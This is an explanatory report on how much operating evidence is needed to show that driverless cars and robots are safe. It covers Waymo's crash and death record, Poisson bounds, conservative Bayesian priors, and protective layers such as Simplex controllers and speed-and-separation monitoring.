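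Miles driven without passengers are unlikely to explain much of the reduction in injury crashes. They could lower the injury count, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that they make up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California. But a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

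### Deaths

Waymo's fleet had driven just short of 275 million miles by June 2026, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. At Waymo's stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet must have passed that distance in early July. But the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's record includes some.

*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a multi-vehicle collision involving an empty Waymo killed a person. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. An oncoming car then struck the rider and drove off, according to the federal incident report summarised in the news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In Dallas in August 2026, a crash involving a Waymo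 killed a pedestrian. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three. The first two happened in cities and months that the hub covers, and are probably two of the three serious crashes it records.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give a 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about three deaths. The record is therefore consistent with a death rate far below the human rate or somewhat above it.

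The human rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison must also include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Leaving them out would reduce Waymo's count to zero and the bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

The units do not quite match either. The 1.09 is a rate of deaths, while Waymo's method counts vehicles in fatal crashes, which gives a higher human rate. If each fatal crash killed one person and involved 1.8 vehicles, the average for police-reported crashes, human drivers would have had about five vehicles in fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet with the same rate would still have two or fewer about 10 per cent of the time.

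Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough miles in its cities to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. IIHS does not report a separate result for deaths either, and its president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Why the comparison takes more miles

A fleet with no deaths can show that its death rate is no higher than a fixed limit once it has driven enough miles for three deaths to be expected at that limit. Even a very safe fleet will eventually have a death, because other people will crash into it, and each death raises the number of miles needed. If the limit is the human rate, the fleet must drive far enough for 4.74 deaths to be expected at that rate after one death, and 6.30 after two. If the fleet is only slightly safer than human drivers, planners have to allow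 for many deaths, as in Kalra and Paddock's examples.

Uncertainty about the human crash rate adds very little to the width of the interval. Waymo tested this by holding its own crash count fixed and varying the number of human miles. Above 100 million human miles, the width hardly changed. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of crashes in the fleet's own record.

The next table uses the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The first three rows are exact Poisson calculations, and the last is Kalra and Paddock's case.

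| Fleet's true death rate | Deaths the test allows | Miles for about an 80% chance of showing an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% below human | 1 | 435 million |
| 80% below human | 2 | 578 million |
| 50% below human | 12 | 1.8 billion |
| 20% below human | more than 100 | 11 billion |

The 11 billion miles that people quote against driverless cars is therefore the figure for showing a small improvement. If Waymo's cars prevent deaths as well as they seem to prevent serious injuries, several hundred million miles could be enough. But the first row assumes no deaths, and the record has three, counting Dallas. The bound will not fall below 1.09 until the fleet's total reaches about 711 million miles with no fourth death. At 4 million miles a week, that would take until the second half of 2028, although a growing fleet or a human rate counted in vehicles would bring the date forward.

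Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argued that the published estimates were far too high. He objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. His method compares two Poisson rates and requires the upper limit on their ratio to be below one. He found that fleets in California, the US as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, while one in Sweden would need 1.9 billion, because Swedish human drivers already kill so few people. He is right about small counts, but he disagrees with Kalra and Paddock less than it seems. Their figure for a record with no deaths is also in the millions. Their figures reach billions for goals such as estimating the death rate closely or proving that a slightly safer fleet is better than human drivers.

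### Records without hours

Waymo is unusual in publishing its driverless mileage. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and IIHS says other operators do not volunteer their mileage, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash. Harkey thinks the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total mileage for all US companies, which it put at about 300 million miles by December 2025. The estimate scales up Waymo's mileage using two figures for its share of the industry. A share of 49 per cent would give about 350 million miles, and a share of 68 per cent about 250 million.

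*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison does not require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, their rate must have fallen by more than the overall crash rate, or risen by less. But the method cannot show whether the overall rate fell.

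A crash count can be misleading without the number of miles driven. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more taxis on the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that monthly incidents rose slightly while incidents per mile driven in California fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the data do not establish that safety improved, but someone who looked only at the count might have concluded that it had declined.

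US counts of robot-related deaths also lack a total of the hours that robots worked, so a rise in deaths could mean that robots have become more dangerous or that more of them work near people.

Makers of new kinds of robot also have far fewer hours to report. A company that ran 20 humanoid robots in a warehouse for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 40,000 hours a year and need 75 years to reach 3 million. After one year without a serious injury, the upper bound on the serious injury rate would be 75 per million hours, or 75 times the target. Even if the robots were very safe, that record would be almost no help in showing it.

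### Who is exposed while the record grows

Supporters of fleet records accept that the public faces the risk before anyone can measure it, because the hours come after deployment. Waymo's figures are based on 183 crashes with a reported injury, and a worse system would have injured more people over the same miles.

They reply that companies can release a system in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began on a small scale in Austin in 2024. Companies can also scale back service. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although it had no reported crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix.

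The rule of three shows roughly how much protection this offers. If a fleet has driven T miles without a serious event, the upper bound on its rate of such events is 3/T. Over another T miles, the company should expect at most three serious events, even at the highest rate the record has not ruled out. If the next stage is only a tenth as long, it should expect at most 0.3. Smaller stages limit the harm a bad system could do before anyone notices, but a fleet that extends its record by a tenth each time needs eight stages to double it. Waymo has moved faster than that, going from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. Staging cannot protect people in the same way at the start, when there is no record from which to calculate a bound.

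Waymo's supporters can also argue that the public would have faced risk anyway, because human drivers would have covered many of the same miles. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is strong if the machine replaces something at least as dangerous and the company has good reason to believe this before the first trip. It is weaker for a humanoid robot replacing a warehouse worker who would probably never have seriously injured a colleague.

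Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses what it calls a safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo does not base this decision on its fleet record, but later uses the crash comparisons to check whether the process worked.

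## The view that evidence from before deployment can replace most of the hours

The rule of three does not account for evidence from before deployment, such as Waymo's safety case. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it gives the same upper bound on the failure rate for a shutdown circuit that engineers have proved correct as for a prototype that nobody has reviewed.

Some reliability researchers think that ignoring evidence from before deployment wastes information. They want the assessor to turn that evidence into a prior and then update it with the operating record, using Bayes' theorem. The evidence could include proofs, design reviews, earlier tests and the history of similar products. If it strongly supports a low hazard rate, the assessor needs fewer failure-free hours. "Confidence" then means the probability that the hazard rate is below the target, unlike in the rule of three.

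### How the shape of a prior can decide the answer

A complete prior gives a probability to every possible hazard rate, and no engineer has evidence detailed enough to set them all. Analysts usually fill the gaps with a smooth, convenient curve. A record with few or no failures does little to correct a badly chosen curve.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the hazard rate is below a target p and can say nothing more about it. An analyst who fits an exponential curve to that belief will reach 95 per cent confidence after only 0.69/p failure-free hours. But the belief is also consistent with a rate that is either exactly p or very slightly above it. No number of failure-free hours could distinguish those two possibilities, so confidence would stay at 90 per cent. The extra five points come from the curve, which puts half its probability below 0.3p, although the assessor had no evidence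 for that.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the required number of failure-free demands can depend on the exact shape of the prior. They start with a uniform prior, under which every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Software that has handled 4,602 demands without failure then has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 without failure. Next, they keep only the total probability that the uniform prior assigns to each of three ranges: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. If the probability can be distributed in any way within each range, the same claim can require 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

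This approach is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates confidence using the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced this approach in 2011, partly because of an argument over the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor has two protection systems, one run by software and a simpler one built from hardware. The software system was originally meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree on whether the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. At one stage people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat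 one in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when an expert's bound on the failure probability can be treated as certain. If the expert has doubt x that the probability is below y, the most pessimistic prior assigns all of that doubt to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as x + y − xy. To treat a bound of one in 1,000 as certain, the expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000.

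Even a short clean record helps a lot, because it rules out systems that fail most of the time. Before any operation, an expert who is 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below one in 2,000 can claim only about one in 95. After 50 clean demands, the expert can claim about one in 1,750.

### The simplest case

Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to the system never failing in the way that matters, and puts all the remaining probability on a hazard rate just above the target p. A system that never fails is certain to have T clean hours, while the other has them with probability exp(−pT). By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the system meets its target is

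θ / (θ + (1 − θ) exp(−pT))

The worst case puts all the doubt on a rate just above p. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, so failure-free hours are strong evidence against such a rate. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the worst case takes T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/p failure-free hours. The last column of the table applies this formula to the warehouse robot, with a target of one serious injury per million hours.

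| Prior probability θ | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.14/p | 5.1 million |
| 25% | 4.04/p | 4.0 million |
| 50% | 2.94/p | 2.9 million |
| 75% | 1.85/p | 1.8 million |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 | none |

With θ at 90 per cent, the fleet of 100 robots could complete the required hours in about 15 months instead of five years. At 50 per cent, the assessor needs almost as many hours as the rule of three requires, and below about 49 per cent the assessor needs more.

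### Sixty-nine million miles instead of 275 million

The best-known use of the method is for driverless cars. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question of how many miles without a death would show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. They extended the work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

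Their assessor has to supply three numbers. The first is an engineering goal, ε, which they set at a hundredth of the human death rate. The second is θ, which is now the prior probability that the car meets this goal. The third is a floor on the death rate, which they put at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre or engine could fail and kill someone even if the software were perfect.

They also assume that every mile carries the same chance of a death and that miles are independent. They admit this may not hold, since developers keep changing the cars. But they argue that the assumption could still be a reasonable first approximation if simple safety subsystems keep the overall rate low and steady while the learned parts change.

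Their theorem shows that the least favourable prior contains only two possible death rates. With no deaths in the record, these are ε and a rate at the limit p that the assessor wants to claim. This is the simplest case again, with ε in place of zero, and for 95 per cent confidence it gives

miles = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If θ is 90 per cent and p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If θ is 10 per cent, it is 476 million. The simplest case gives almost the same figures, 69 million and 472 million, because ε is very small compared with p. The 69 million is therefore calculated from the human death rate and an assumed θ, without data about any particular car.

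The method works only if the goal, ε, is well below the claimed limit. With θ at 90 per cent, it takes more miles than the rule of three if the claimed limit is less than about a third above ε. If the claimed limit is below ε, no number of failure-free miles will support it.

### What a death does to the saving

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the miles needed when the record includes deaths. Their table compares the conservative method with Kalra and Paddock's test and two standard smooth priors.

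| Method | 43 deaths, claimed rate 0.872 per 100 million miles | One death, claimed rate 0.412 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock's test | 4.97 billion miles | 243 million miles |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative method, θ = 90% | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The top row gives the miles needed to show that a car with the claimed rate is better than human drivers. The other rows give the miles needed to show that its rate is below the claimed rate, which is harder. For one death, the ordinary multiplier of 4.74 gives 1.15 billion miles, as does the uniform prior. The fair comparison is with the conservative method's 3.88 billion miles, which is over three times as many.

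A death raises the requirement this much because it changes which prior is least favourable. The 90 per cent that sat at ε moves down to the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death is very strong evidence against the car being good. The answer is now sensitive to the floor, which hardly mattered before. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the 3.88 billion to about 2.2 billion.

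The same theorem can be applied to the claim that a car is no worse than human drivers. With no deaths, it would take about 69 million miles to support this claim. After one death, it would take about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million using the ordinary bound. After three deaths, the number in Waymo's record, it would take about 4.5 billion, compared with 711 million using the ordinary bound. For a fleet like Waymo's, this prior therefore increases the miles needed instead of reducing them. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra caution as in the interest of public safety, because it keeps hidden optimism out of the prior.

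### Evidence that there are no faults

Some of the evidence engineers collect before deployment can support a claim that software has no faults, rather than a claim about its failure rate. In *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) describe two extreme positions on critical software. People who take the "statistical" position want reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" want convincing signs that the software has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini point out that these positions call for different evidence, and that people often confuse the two kinds of claim.

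For very simple software, the evidence for perfection can be excellent. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that a 32-core computer could test every possible input to a small control program within 24 hours. The program takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, giving about 134 million combinations. Such a test leaves no untested input on which the program could fail, though it could still miss a mistake in the requirements or a difference between the test hardware and the real hardware. The approach quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A picture made of only 30 black or white pixels has eight times as many combinations.

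Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend the belief that a system is perfect than the belief that its failure rate is tiny. If a system is simple and parts of it have been formally verified, an expert can argue that its designers may have got it completely right. An expert who thinks a system is too complex to be correct would find it much harder to argue that it will almost never fail.

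A belief that a program probably has no faults also supports much longer predictions. Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior for ignorance, a program that has run without failure for some time has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. If the prior probability that it has no faults is 90 per cent, its chance of surviving any further period is at least 90 per cent, because a faultless program does not acquire faults by running. The table compares predictions from the two priors, with the remaining 10 per cent of the second placed as unfavourably as possible.

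| Further running, relative to the clean run so far | Chance of no failure, ignorance prior | Chance of no failure, 90% prior for no faults |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 92.7% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 90.5% |

The 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example fly about 100 million hours over their lives. Even if testers had somehow shown that a program's failure rate was below 10⁻⁷ per hour, up to ten failures could still be expected across the fleet. But if the program is 90 per cent likely to be free of faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail on any of the aircraft.

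Rushby (2014) proposed this as a theory of what software certification does. Following a standard gives some confidence that a program has no faults, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction that it will run without failing. On this theory, civil aviation's practice of certifying software without a failure rate makes more sense than its critics allow. Rushby presented the theory as a hypothesis that still needed experimental tests.

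The least favourable rate is different in each row of the table, so an analyst who finds the worst prior for one claim and reuses it for another can get an answer that is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues give examples in which this happens even though the analyst was trying to be cautious.

A single failure also disproves the belief that a system has no faults. Salako and Muhammad note that if the assessor has stated only the probability that the system has no faults, the guaranteed chance of future success falls to zero after a failure, however long the clean record was. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the system would still be very reliable even if it has faults.

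### Who can justify 90 per cent for a learned policy?

Nobody expects a learned policy, such as a neural network that drives a car, to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues extended the conservative method to records with failures because AI systems do fail. Their θ is the probability that the death rate is very low, not that the car is free of faults, so it gives no lasting guarantee for a fleet. A fleet that exactly met their goal of a hundredth of the human death rate would have about one death on average in 10 billion miles, and only a 34 per cent chance of none.

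They suggest that the 90 per cent confidence could come from separate safety subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. They do not claim that anyone can reach it by examining the learned policy. The subsystems might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods. The assessor would start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that had turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and would lower it to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation could raise it again. The argument then depends mostly on evidence about the safety subsystems, and it works only if they can prevent the deaths in question.

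The history would be much harder to find for the learned policy itself. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, an assessor with no other knowledge needs eight successes out of eight to be 90 per cent sure that the next will succeed. Here a success would be an earlier driving system whose death rate was at most a hundredth of the human rate. Confirming one such system by the rule of three would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

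Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that finding support for strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem", and in 2020 that it "requires investigation". Other specialists have not solved it since. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the UK's defence science laboratory for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. In their method, assessors list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, such as poor test coverage, and then answer them. But they describe turning those answers into a numerical confidence as very much a research topic, and say the approach will often be qualitative. Salako and Muhammad still list how best to get even partial priors from mixed evidence as an open question.

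The dispute over Sizewell B shows how difficult this can be even for ordinary software. Large-scale testing after the reactor was licensed did support the weaker claim of one in 1,000 with high confidence. That is encouraging for modest claims about conventional programs, but a claim of one death in 9 billion miles for a learned driver is much stronger.

### If the prior is wrong

With θ at 90 per cent, 0.75/p clean hours only roughly double the odds that the system meets its target, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A system with a hazard rate exactly at the limit would get through that many hours without an event 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the longer test that the rule of three requires. A system with ten times the limit would pass the short test less than once in 1,000 attempts, but one that is only somewhat too dangerous would often pass, so the assessor depends on the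 prior to exclude such systems.

The next table shows the confidence that the same 0.75/p clean hours would justify if the assessor should have started with a lower θ.

| Prior the evidence really supports | Confidence after 0.75/p clean hours | Further clean hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | none |
| 75% | 86% | 1.10/p |
| 50% | 68% | 2.20/p |
| 10% | 19% | 4.39/p |

For the driverless car, lowering θ from 90 to 50 per cent raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 273 million. Almost all of the reduction from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million therefore depends on whether θ should be nearer 90 per cent or 50, and two reasonable assessors could easily disagree by that much.

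The record can mislead an assessor even if the prior is sound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that allows or blocks a driverless car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. Salako and Muhammad find that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data conservatively. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to runs that are not independent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Both approaches require the assessor to state and defend further beliefs.

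## The view that a separate protective layer should carry the safety claim

Zhao and colleagues suggested that confidence in a driverless car could come from simple subsystems that bring it to a safe stop. Some engineers go further and want most of the safety claim to rest on a protective layer, a separate, simpler mechanism that steps in when the main system behaves dangerously. They argue that if nobody can show that a learned policy meets a strict target, designers should build the machine so that the policy doesn't have to meet it.

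In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini advised engineers to put safety functions into separate subsystems, as simple as possible, and to search those for dangerous failures rather than for every departure from the intended behaviour. They noted that some plans did the opposite, such as running all of an aircraft's software on a few large computers. As a precedent, they cited a 1991 draft guideline for British nuclear plants, under which a plant's safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from other, separate mechanisms.

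### Splitting the target

If every failure of the layer on a demand (an occasion when it has to act) causes harm, then

harm rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the safety target is 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour. Testing the whole machine would take 30 million hours without a serious injury. If the learned policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, the protective layer can fail on one demand in 10,000 and the machine will still meet the target. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

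But at one demand per 1,000 hours, 30,000 demands take 30 million hours to arrive. Splitting the target differently doesn't reduce the hours. If demands arrive at rate d and the layer is allowed to fail with probability q on each, it needs to handle 3/q demands without a failure. That takes 3/(qd) hours, and qd is the original target. A better policy produces fewer demands, so the layer can be weaker, but its record also grows more slowly.

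So the layer saves time only if engineers can create demands faster than they occur in use, or can verify the layer by analysis. The next table assumes a test rig that produces one realistic demand a minute.

| Demands from the learned policy | Allowed failure probability | Clean demands needed | Time on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| One per 100 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7 months |
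| One per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| One per 10,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 2 days |

The learned policy still matters because its demand rate determines how reliable the protective layer must be. A demand rate of this size is easy to measure. The fleet of 100 warehouse robots collects 10,000 hours in about a week. If it records ten demands in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound is 1.7 demands per 1,000 hours. Using that bound instead of the estimate raises the number of demands needed in the rig test from 30,000 to about 51,000.

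Making the demands realistic is much harder. The failure probability is an average over the demands the policy creates, so sending the same upright dummy across a well-lit test floor 30,000 times gives little evidence about how the layer would handle a person kneeling behind a pallet. If the policy tends to make mistakes in the same dust or glare that blinds the layer's sensors, real demands will be harder than average. A new version of the policy can also change the mix of demands.

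### The nuclear limit today

British regulators have kept the limit of one in 10,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives it as the best claim that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves. For the policy that makes one demand per 1,000 hours, a layer at this limit would just reach 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a policy that makes one demand per 100 hours, it would fall short by a factor of ten.

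Without a robust justification, ONR expects an operator to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for the protective layer. To claim a lower failure rate, the operator has to show that the developers followed good practice throughout and that a team independent of the suppliers has examined the finished system. ONR strongly recommends statistical testing as part of the evidence, and usually wants failure probabilities demonstrated at 95 to 99 per cent confidence. Showing at 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no worse than one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

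ONR also warns its inspectors about plants that combine several weak computer-based systems and multiply together the small risk reductions from each. The same kind of software fault could defeat all of them, so ONR allows such systems a combined claim of only about one failure in ten demands. This would be a useful rule for a robot maker who wants to count a prompt filter, a motion checker and a second neural network as three separate barriers. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of those systems uses a computer, ONR wants another that does not use one.

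These expectations also apply to new technology. Eleven regulators and technical bodies state in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) that their common positions still apply to robotics, autonomous systems and machine learning in nuclear plants.

### When two probabilities can be multiplied

A system and its backup usually fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates, because some demands are harder than others for both. Suppose that neither system affects the other, that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. But both systems fail on 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of demands, which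 is one in 10,000, or a hundred times as often.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) identify two probabilities that can legitimately be multiplied. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and everyone accepts that it will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that it may be "perfect", meaning free of dangerous faults. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

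The system cannot fail if A works or if B is perfect. So a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

probability of system failure on demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because B either has a dangerous fault or doesn't, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that A has failed may suggest that this demand was hard, but it does not change the chance that B contains a fault. For two channels that are both merely reliable, the assessor would also need to know how strongly the demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and that is about as difficult to measure as the failure rate of the whole system.

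In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. To account for this, Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability C to the existence of a fault that affects both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no such fault.

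They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵ because of C. They also cite Littlewood and Povyakalo's method, which avoids C by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

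A learned policy that drives a robot runs continuously rather than on demand, so Littlewood and Rushby's version for a *monitor* fits it better. A monitor watches a working system and raises an alarm or stops it when it becomes dangerous. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the system's rate of dangerous failures multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for sensors and other parts that they share. Aviation guidelines already use this idea, suggesting that a function needing the highest assurance level, A, can combine a main channel developed only to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

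### How much the claim of perfection saves

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the theorem to computers that must finish each calculation by a deadline. Their full-featured channel needs 4,605 failure-free hours to show, at 99 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one deadline in 1,000 hours. They think an assessor could judge that a simple, carefully analysed second channel has a probability of being imperfect below 10⁻³, and possibly below 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴, the pair reaches 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Showing that rate by direct testing at the same confidence would take 46 million hours, so the assessor's judgement about the second channel replaces 99.99 per cent of the testing.

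That belief can be wrong. Burns and Littlewood describe a timing analysis for the CAN bus, a network that connects computers in cars. Researchers published a proof of the analysis in 1994, and manufacturers later used it in at least 20 million cars. In 2007 other researchers found a flaw that could make its results unsafe. In another case, a processor handbook gave the wrong delay for one instruction. Neither error would have caused a missed deadline, because the designs had time to spare. Still, a proof can fail because its theory or its data is wrong, even if every step in a particular application is correct.

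Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing them. If the final tests reveal a dangerous failure, they want the developers to replace the whole channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", so the approach does not depend entirely on perfection.

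Unlike a measured rate of 10⁻⁷, a bound of 10⁻⁷ from the theorem averages over the possibilities that the monitor is perfect and that it is not. Suppose a policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect. The 100-robot warehouse fleet runs for 584,000 hours a year, so it should cause at most 0.06 injuries a year on average. The fleet causes none if the monitor is perfect, but if the monitor is imperfect, every robot has the same fault and the fleet could cause up to 584 a year. The operator would presumably stop the fleet long before it caused that many, but the first injuries would come much sooner than the average implies.

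### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture lets a machine use an unverified controller. It pairs an advanced controller, such as a neural network, with a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the general idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The decision module works out where the machine would be after carrying it out, and whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from there. If so, the machine follows the command; otherwise, the baseline controller takes over. The module does not judge whether the command is otherwise a good one.

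For example, suppose a warehouse cart travels at up to 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and checks its position every tenth of a second. It needs 1 metre to stop, and can cover another 0.2 metres before the next check. If the decision module starts braking whenever a fixed obstacle is less than 1.2 metres away, the cart will stop in time, whatever the advanced controller commands. Engineers have to verify the brakes, the distance sensor and one comparison, but not the neural network. For a moving person, they also need a limit on how fast the person can approach.

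The system has to switch before the situation becomes dangerous, but switching too early wastes much of the advanced controller's ability. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) addresses this by computing, as the machine runs, which states it could reach, instead of relying only on a safe region that engineers worked out in advance.

For some machines, even the baseline controller is too complicated to verify for every situation. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) describe a variant called Black-Box Simplex, in which neither controller needs verification in advance. The baseline controller supplies a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety after the advanced controller's next move. The decision module checks that sequence and, if it is safe, stores it and allows the move. If a later check fails, the machine follows the last stored sequence. Safety then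 depends mostly on the decision module, which needs an accurate model of the machine and enough time to finish its calculations.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

Industrial robots have long used simpler protective functions. One uses a light curtain, a laser scanner or a gate switch to stop the robot when a person enters its area. The robot can run any policy inside a fence, provided that the fence and the stop work.

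People and robots that share a space need a moving boundary between them, enforced by a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. The safety controller measures the distance to the nearest person and calculates how far both could travel before the robot stops. For example, a robot might move towards a person at 1 metre per second, react in 0.1 seconds and take another 0.4 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a usual design assumption, covers 0.8 metres in that half-second. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.2 while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 1.1 metres, plus allowances for errors in measured positions and for an outstretched arm. Below that distance, the controller has to slow or stop the robot.

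*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it mild. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, gives pressure and force limits for different parts of the body. If a robot presses someone against a surface, for example, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. Designers can meet such limits with lighter arms, padding, lower speeds and motors with limited force. But the limits assume a known tool and workpiece, and an arm that meets them can still be dangerous if it carries a knife.

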